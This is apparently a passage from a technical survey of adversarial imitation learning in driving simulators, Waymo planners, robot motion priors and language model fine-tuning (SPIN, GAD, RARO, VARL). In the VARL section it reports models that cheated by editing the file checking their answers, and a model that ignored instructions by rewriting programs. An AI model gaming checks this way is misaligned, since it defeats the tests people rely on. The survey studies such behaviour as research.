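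Multi-agent GAIL can be set up in three ways. Agents with a common goal share one discriminator, agents with unrelated goals have one each, and two direct opponents receive opposite rewards. In one simulated test, two-legged walkers carried a long plank together. The demonstrations came from flat ground with a heavy load, but the learners had to cross bumps with a lighter one. With ten demonstrations, walkers trained by behavioural cloning failed 39.8% of the time, while those trained with GAIL failed 26.2% of the time. GAIL probably did better because its learners could practise on the bumpy ground, though the test didn't isolate that cause.

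Scaling up to many agents is still hard. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, notes that agents trained independently disrupt one another's learning, while controlling them all centrally can require too much computation.

A year after PS-GAIL, *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) added hand-written penalties to it. A car lost R points for a collision or for leaving the road, and R/2 for braking harder than 3 m/s². The resulting method is called Reward Augmented Imitation Learning (RAIL) and is unrelated to the risk-averse RAIL. All three penalized events became less common. Lane changes and the gaps between cars also became more like those of human drivers, though no penalty applied to them.

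In principle, the learner can still match the expert if the penalties apply only to things the recorded drivers never do. But people sometimes brake hard, so a penalty strong enough to eliminate hard braking would make the traffic less realistic. Self-driving software tested among such cautious drivers could look safer than it is.

Simulated drivers also need to keep a consistent style. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) describes a test on a simulated oval track with aggressive, passive, speeding and tailgating drivers. GAIL kept to a driver's style for about ten seconds, then drifted towards an average style. InfoGAIL doesn't solve this because it draws its latent code at random, so a policy that takes over from a tailgater may get the code for a passive driver. Burn-InfoGAIL, a variant that infers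 the code from what the driver has just done, had the lowest error for most of a 30-second run.

### Waymo's planners

Controlling a self-driving car is a harder test than simulating the traffic around it, because the car has to follow a given route. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner for this task, trained at Waymo on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A search over a road map chose the route, and the learned policy drove the car along it.

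Waymo trained the policy with MGAIL, Baram and colleagues' model-based version of GAIL, but didn't need to learn a forward model. Its simulator defined an action as the change in the car's position and heading, so the next state was the current state plus the action, and derivatives could pass through that addition.

The best planner, which added a cloning loss to MGAIL, succeeded on 98.2% of 82,198 test segments, compared with 98.6% for the recorded drives. Success meant following the route without colliding or leaving the road, and this combined score does not show a large difference in safety. The planner collided in 0.77% of segments, compared with 0.05% for the recordings, but made up most of the difference by leaving the route less often. It collided about once every 22 minutes of driving, though the collision rate would probably be lower if the surrounding traffic could react.

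The next table covers 18,593 segments where the map showed more than one route. It gives percentages of segments, first for the route the recorded driver was following and then for a different route.

| Policy | Success, recorded route | Collision, recorded route | Success, new route | Collision, new route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 92.2 | 4.9 | 80.3 | 11.1 |
| MGAIL | 95.9 | 1.3 | 88.1 | 4.8 |
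| MGAIL and cloning | 97.1 | 0.7 | 89.7 | 4.4 |

Every policy did worse on new routes, but MGAIL's performance dropped less than behavior cloning's. Part of the drop came from the simulator, because recorded traffic can't make room for a car that turns where the original went straight. In a smaller set of busier scenes, replacing the nearest road users with learned ones that could react cut the best policy's collision rate on new routes from 14.1% to 7.3%.

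Bronstein and colleagues named driving real vehicles as the next step, so their figures are not evidence of how Waymo's public taxis perform.

### Rare and difficult scenes

Another Waymo-led team tested whether imitation alone can handle the scenes most likely to end in a crash. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, ranked recorded segments with a classifier that predicted whether an existing planner would have a collision or near miss in them. They then compared four policies:

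- cloning;
- MGAIL;
- soft actor-critic (SAC), trained only on a safety reward;
- BC-SAC, which combines cloning with that safety reward.

The safety reward penalises the car for coming within one metre of another vehicle, in proportion to how far inside that limit it gets, and applies a similar penalty near the edge of the road. The policy has to learn good driving in general from the demonstrations, because the reward covers only these two hazards.

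The table gives the percentage of segments with a collision or a departure from the road, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows how far the car travelled along its route relative to the recorded driver. All four policies trained on the hardest 10% of scenes.

| Policy | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Unselected scenes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
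| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
| SAC | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

(The unselected scenes came from a separate collection, so that column isn't directly comparable with the others.)

On the hardest 1% of scenes, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL. On unselected scenes, MGAIL did slightly better, but the difference was within the variation between runs. BC-SAC's safety reward therefore helped where there were the fewest demonstrations.

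The choice of training scenes mattered at least as much. When MGAIL trained on all the data, its failure rate on the hardest 1% of scenes was 7.28%. Training on only the hardest 10% reduced those failures by 42%, without any safety reward.

Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures of each policy by type. MGAIL had 16 minor side collisions and BC-SAC had eight. The researchers suspect that MGAIL is insensitive to small collisions during otherwise realistic driving because it has no explicit penalty for them. This is plausible, since a car that clips a wing mirror is only a few centimetres from where a good driver would be, and a discriminator may give both positions nearly the same score.

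### Driving research since 2025

Recent work on simulated traffic still uses adversarial imitation, but with changes to address known faults. *DecompGAIL* (2025) found that when a discriminator sees a whole traffic scene, its score for one car can depend on how neighbouring cars interact with each other or with the road. The car can then lose reward because two other cars drove badly. The method suppresses these irrelevant signals by scoring the realism of the scene and of the car's interactions separately.

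AIRL's termination bias can make crashing score higher than driving on. For example, if the reward averages −2 per step with 50 steps left, driving on adds −100 points, while crashing immediately adds 0. To correct this, *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) adds a constant of 5 to each step's reward, which would make driving on worth 150 points in this example.

A fixed constant may become too small as the discriminator improves and the rewards become more negative. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) therefore adjusts the constant during training to keep the average reward at a chosen level. Both corrections add the designer's judgement that the car should stay on the road, so they work as a mild safety reward.

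Recent planners for the self-driving car itself mostly don't use GAIL's discriminator. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes imitation learning from large recorded datasets as the dominant approach, and reports that recent combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning reduce or drop adversarial reward learning. Its own planner is a small network trained by standard reinforcement learning in a simulator that replays recorded traffic. *RAD-2* (2026) has a generator and a discriminator, but it isn't a form of GAIL because it trains the discriminator by reinforcement learning.

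Recent driving papers still argue for an explicit reward, although the adversarial method has fallen out of use. *DynVLA* (2026) says that imitation tends to produce "human-like but unsafe trajectories", and adds a second training stage that rewards a standard driving score. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) points to examples of bad human driving in a widely used dataset, which a faithful imitator would copy. In *ExploreVLA* (2026), after the imitation stage, the model hit a vehicle, passed dangerously close to pedestrians or ran a stop sign in selected scenes. Reinforcement learning with an explicit reward corrected these cases. The examples show that such errors can be fixed, but not how often they occur.

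### Motion priors for characters and robots

Animators and roboticists often have recordings of how a body should move, such as clips of someone walking and running, but none of the task they want it to perform, such as reaching a particular door. *AMP* (2021), the paper that introduced adversarial motion priors, uses reinforcement learning to maximise a weighted sum of two rewards. A discriminator trained on the clips gives a *style reward* for natural movement, and a hand-written *task reward* sets the goal.

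Motion capture records poses but not the forces behind them, so the discriminator doesn't take actions as input. It also doesn't need information about which clip suits the current task. If the task rewards a higher speed, the character can switch from walking to running because running then gives a higher total reward.

The weights on the task and style rewards determine which gait scores higher when the two conflict. Suppose one gait reaches the target speed by sliding its feet, with a task reward of 1.0 and a style reward of 0.2. Another looks natural but is a little slow, with a task reward of 0.8 and a style reward of 0.7. With equal weights, the natural gait scores higher, 0.75 to 0.60. If the task has 90% of the weight, the sliding gait scores higher, 0.92 to 0.79.

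This aim differs from GAIL's because the character doesn't have to match how often the clips show each movement. A task may need only one of the movements, so a learner that drops some of the recorded behaviours can still succeed. The discriminator can still become too accurate, as Diwan and colleagues measured, but the task reward keeps providing a signal when the style reward stops varying.

Researchers have also used motion priors on physical robots. PhysHSI trained a humanoid policy in simulation and then ran it on a real robot, which carried boxes, sat down, lay down and stood up. The 2025 study that learned from recordings of dogs also ran its policy on a real four-legged robot. A second controller, trained for the task, chose among the learned behaviours, which is one way to switch a latent code. Both robot tests were research trials, so they don't show how reliable the policies would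 be in public use.

The *adversarial differential discriminator*, also introduced in 2025, is for characters that must follow one particular recording. Its input is the difference between the character's movement and the recording at the same moment. Perfect tracking makes every difference zero, so the discriminator needs only one positive example, a list of zeros. It learns how heavily to penalise each kind of error, which designers previously had to tune by hand. It is less useful when the character has to choose its own movements, because it needs a reference for every moment.

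A discriminator can also be combined with a supervised signal instead of a task reward. In *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a large "teacher" network on the demonstrations. It scores the learner's behaviour as a discriminator would and suggests an action in each state the learner visits. The scores encourage exploration, while the suggested actions keep the learner close to the expert. This resembles DAgger, except that the suggestions come from the network rather than an expert, so they may be poor in states far from the demonstrations. On six robot benchmarks, the method outperformed strong baselines, and using both signals worked better than using either alone.

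### How strong is the case for an explicit reward?

Many of these systems combine imitation with an explicit reward, but for different reasons. In AMP, the reward defines a goal that the recordings don't contain, so the method can't perform the task without it. In driving, the reward penalises events that are too rare or too slight for the discriminator to discourage reliably.

The most direct evidence from driving comes from the 2019 traffic study, which added penalties to an existing adversarial method and kept the discriminator. Lu and colleagues' experiment was much larger, but it combined the safety reward with behavioral cloning, so it supports using the reward but doesn't show that a discriminator is worth keeping alongside it. None of the four policies they compared was MGAIL with the same safety reward, which would have tested that.

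Bronstein and colleagues trained a planner with a discriminator and a cloning loss but no safety reward, and its average success came close to the expert's. But they write that any imitation model used for planning needs additional safety measures to enforce hard constraints such as avoiding collisions.

An explicit reward also brings back a problem that imitation was meant to avoid, because the designer may leave something out. Lu and colleagues' reward covered only the distance to other vehicles and to the edge of the road. Moving into another lane caused seven of BC-SAC's 40 sampled failures and none of MGAIL's. In another 15, a replayed car hit BC-SAC after BC-SAC had left the recorded path, compared with six for MGAIL. BC-SAC also covered only 88% of the recorded distance, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much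 of the lost distance with little effect on safety, but a large one made the driving worse.

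## How is adversarial imitation used to train language models?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrations are answers from people or from a stronger model. The standard way to train on these answers is behavioural cloning, called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) in this setting. It raises the probability of each token in the recorded answer, given the tokens before it.

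Compounding error also affects language models. During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model always continues text from the demonstrations, but in use it continues its own output. If each token has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, a 500-token answer has about a 39% chance of containing at least one mistake.

### A whole answer as one action

Most adversarial methods for language models treat the prompt as the state and the complete answer as a single action that ends the episode. This set-up is called a *contextual bandit*. The prompts come from a fixed list whatever the model does, so the learner and expert face the same states equally often. Matching occupancy measures then only requires matching the expert's distribution of answers to each prompt. The bias from episode endings also disappears, because every episode has one step.

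The policy step gets simpler as well. Suppose the new policy π maximises the reward r minus β times its KL divergence from the previous policy, πₖ. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best choice satisfies

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/πₖ(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt

There are no later states here, but in a longer task this log-ratio would also include their value, an ambiguity that AIRL tries to remove.

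The simplification has drawbacks. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^2500 possible answers of 500 tokens, and one score for the whole answer doesn't show which tokens made it high or low. The model also still writes one token at a time, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the answer.

### Self-play as adversarial imitation

In SPIN, a self-play method from 2024, the previous version of a model answers each prompt in a supervised fine-tuning dataset. The reward for an answer is the log-ratio of the new version's probability for that answer to the previous version's probability. The new version is trained to make this reward higher for the dataset's answer than for the previous version's answer, so the model acts as its own discriminator.

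*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) is the same kind of game as GAIL with a different penalty ψ. SPIN's usual logistic loss corresponds to minimising a KL divergence, and a linear loss corresponds to minimising total variation distance. Both results assume a limit on the reward that SPIN doesn't enforce, so training can keep widening the reward gap between the dataset's answer and the model's even when the dataset's answer is no better.

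Their own algorithm, SPIF, penalises the square of the reward, averaged over both sources of answers. If the expert gives an answer with probability p and the model with probability q, the best reward is

(p − q)/(c(p + q)) = (2D − 1)/c

where c is the strength of the penalty and D = p/(p + q) as before. The reward therefore always lies between −1/c and 1/c. The corresponding measure of mismatch is a Pearson χ² divergence between the expert's answers and an equal mixture of the expert's and the model's. In practice, SPIF uses least squares to push β times the log-ratio towards 1/c for the dataset's answers and −1/c for the model's, with an extra penalty on large changes.

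A smaller limit on the reward also tightens the convergence bound, which shrinks like 1/√K over K rounds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bound covers the average of all the policies, while users keep the last one.

Three models were trained on 50,000 examples, with five random seeds. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks (ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande). For the self-play methods, this is the accuracy after three rounds.

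| Model | Before training | SFT | SPIN | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

SPIN did not meaningfully outperform SFT, and SPIF's lead over SFT was smallest on the largest model. All four benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they don't measure whether the models' written answers became more like the dataset's. SPIN and SPIF differed more clearly in stability, as SPIN's gradients started near 10,000 in size and fell to about 0.0001, while SPIF's mostly stayed between 10 and 100.

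### Distillation from text alone

*Distillation* trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". If the teacher's token probabilities are available, the student can match them directly, but companies that sell access to their models often return only text. *SODA* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the teacher's answers as the dominant approach when only text is available.

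Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, proposed Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output that scores answers. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the teacher and one from the student, with the loss −log σ(teacher's score − student's score), where σ is the sigmoid function. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO favours those that score above the group's average, after dividing each difference from the average by the group's standard deviation.

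Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that the best possible score is log(p/q) plus a constant for each prompt, where p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the answer. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant. GAD's reward is therefore AIRL's formula, not GAIL's, apart from GRPO's rescaling.

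Ye and colleagues used about 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat. Both networks needed a warm-up epoch, in which the student trained by SFT. On held-out prompts, a seven-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with full GAD, 49.0 without the discriminator's warm-up, and 49.2 with SFT. Human annotators preferred GAD's answers to SFT's more than half the time in almost all comparisons.

Ma and colleagues later repeated the comparison with other judges. The table gives average scores for the same student, Qwen2.5-7B, on four sets of prompts. A score of 50 means the judge rated the student's answers as highly as the reference answers.

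| Study and judge | Before | SFT | GAD | GAD with old answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, GPT-4o | 48.4 | 48.6 | 50.2 | – |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Ma and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |

GAD's lead over SFT ranges from 0.1 to 1.9 points depending on the judge, a small gain for a method that needs reinforcement learning and a second network. Another replication, *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found that GAD scored below SFT on two of four prompt sets with its smallest student, a one-billion-parameter model.

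The last column shows the fix from Ma and colleagues. Half of each discriminator batch comes from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, while the student still learns only from fresh answers. This raised scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD across two students and three judges.

Cui and colleagues found a different weakness. The discriminator only has to score the teacher's answer above the student's, but GRPO learns only from score differences among the student's own answers. For a given average student score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all eight student answers get the same score. When the scores are nearly equal, GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation, which magnifies noise. In one full GAD run, about 8.5% of groups had a score spread less than 15% of the overall spread. Combining a penalty that spreads the scores out with a transformation that widens the larger gaps cut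 that share to under 2% and raised the score on held-out prompts from 48.4 to 50.2.

### Learning to reason without a verifier

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Reinforcement learning can train this skill if a program, called a *verifier*, can check the answers. Demonstrations often contain only the final answer, so a model trained on them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no reasoning to copy.

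*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) replaces the verifier with a discriminator. In its method, RARO, one language model serves as both the learner and a "critic". The critic is shown the expert's answer and the learner's answer to the same question, reasons in writing, and then either identifies one as the expert's or declares a tie. In the mathematical tasks, the critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so it should declare a tie whenever its confidence is below 55%. The learner gets 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

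The table gives accuracy, except for poetry, where it gives the percentage of poems that GPT-5 preferred to the human original. Countdown puzzles require combining four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath contains general mathematics problems.

| Task and model size | SFT | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
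| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

The gains over SFT are large, but they come from longer reasoning as well as from the adversarial reward. On Countdown, RARO scored 33.1% when limited to 256 tokens, while SFT scored 40.7% at every limit. The mathematical tasks are also easier for the critic than the phrase "without a verifier" suggests. In DeepMath the expert's answer is the correct one, so the critic can do well by checking whether the two answers agree. Poetry is a better test of the intended use, though the result depends on GPT-5's judgments.

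### A discriminator that counts only when the answer passes

Even a good verifier doesn't check everything. For example, a program can pass all its tests after a needless rewrite. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) combines a verifier with a discriminator in a method called VARL. The reward is the discriminator's output D if the answer passes the verifier, and 0 if it fails.

The average reward is therefore the pass rate times the average D among passing answers. Since D lies between 0 and 1, a passing answer never receives a negative reward, as it could with AIRL's formula, and no answer's reward can exceed 1. With the best possible discriminator, this reward corresponds to a bounded measure of mismatch called the Vincze–Le Cam divergence.

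The discriminator trains only on the learner's answers that pass the verifier, because its score has no effect on the others. If it also trained on failing answers, it could do well by spotting obvious errors, which the verifier already catches. To keep the learner from returning to old ways of fooling the discriminator, each batch of its passing answers is half recent ones and half a random sample of all earlier ones. The discriminator's training pauses whenever its accuracy exceeds 80%.

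Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks:

- **Fixing bugs.** The demonstrations were 22,000 human corrections to Python programs. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the verifier alone, with edits about as small as people's. The model trained on the verifier alone rewrote programs from scratch, although its instructions said not to.
- **Writing stories.** The "verifier" was a language model that compared each story with a human one. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, according to a different judge. Training on the verifier alone won slightly more often, but over half its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.
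- **Solving number puzzles with a flawed test.** The model could cheat by editing the file that checked its answer. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% and cheated about 1% of the time. Models trained by SFT and then on the verifier cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

A discriminator-only version, rewarded with the discriminator's score D whether or not the answer passed, kept the human style but hardly improved performance on any task, and did not improve bug-fixing accuracy at all. Training with RARO's critic did improve correctness, probably because the critic wrote out its reasoning and compared the learner's answer with the expert's. When Cai and colleagues removed the written reasoning, the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.9%. When they removed the comparison instead, it fell to 36.9%.

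Multiplying the two rewards instead of adding them mattered most in the puzzle task. Suppose a cheating answer has D = 0.02, an honest correct one has D = 0.5, and the other reward is 1 for both. Multiplication gives 0.02 and 0.5, while addition gives 1.02 and 1.5. Cheating is easy to learn, so a reward of 1.02 is enough to encourage it. In bug fixing, multiplying and adding worked about equally well.

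The puzzle result is surprisingly good because 10% of the demonstrations also cheated. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the model had written the answer. That would explain why cheating rose around step 30 and then fell, but not why it stayed at 1%. If the learner cheats in 1% of its answers and the demonstrations in 10%, the best discriminator gives cheating a D of 0.91 and honest answers 0.48, which should push cheating back up. Perhaps the learner by then produced too few cheating answers to learn from that reward. If so, VARL benefited from dropping a rare behaviour, a failure that could also make a driving policy lose its emergency stop.

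### Style, exploits and lost variety

The story task provides the clearest case of a discriminator fixing on surface style. VARL's discriminator normally read short descriptions of each story's plot, characters and style. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text instead, it relied heavily on length. The learner's stories then fluctuated widely in length and received lower rewards from the verifier.

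Length may also have inflated GAD's scores. On held-out prompts, the 14-billion-parameter student's answers averaged 439 tokens with GAD, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 for the SFT student. A perfect imitator would match the teacher's length, but GPT-4o, which scored the answers, was instructed to consider their level of detail. The effect of length on the scores is only a conjecture, since Ye and colleagues don't compare answers of equal length. SFT also imitates surface features. Its student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than GAD's did, yet GPT-4o gave it a lower score.

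The language model can also learn to exploit the discriminator, a problem SFT avoids because it has no learned reward. When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student began to write answers of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 training steps. They saw no such collapse over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning. But continued updates aren't always enough. RARO normally trains its critic on old answers as well as new ones. Without the old answers, the critic's reward swung sharply after about 300 steps, until the critic rated every comparison a tie. Cai and colleagues infer that the learner was cycling through tricks the critic no longer detected. Even with the old answers, rewards oscillated on the poetry task, and they are unsure how much of the oscillation reflects real differences between equally good styles.

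There is less evidence about variety. In theory, GAD should concentrate on a few of the teacher's kinds of answer, while SFT should try to cover them all. Ye and colleagues confirmed this only in a toy problem with ten possible outputs, so it is still a conjecture that a full-sized GAD student loses variety. Damani and colleagues studied variety in stories by having GPT-5.5 label 200 stories from each method on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing. Training on the verifier alone produced the least varied stories and the ones furthest from human stories, while VARL's were much closer. SFT moved the model further from human stories than it had been before training, and its stories lost coherence and got stuck repeating themselves. These figures measure variety across the whole set of stories, so they could miss a model that writes almost the same story every time it gets the same prompt.
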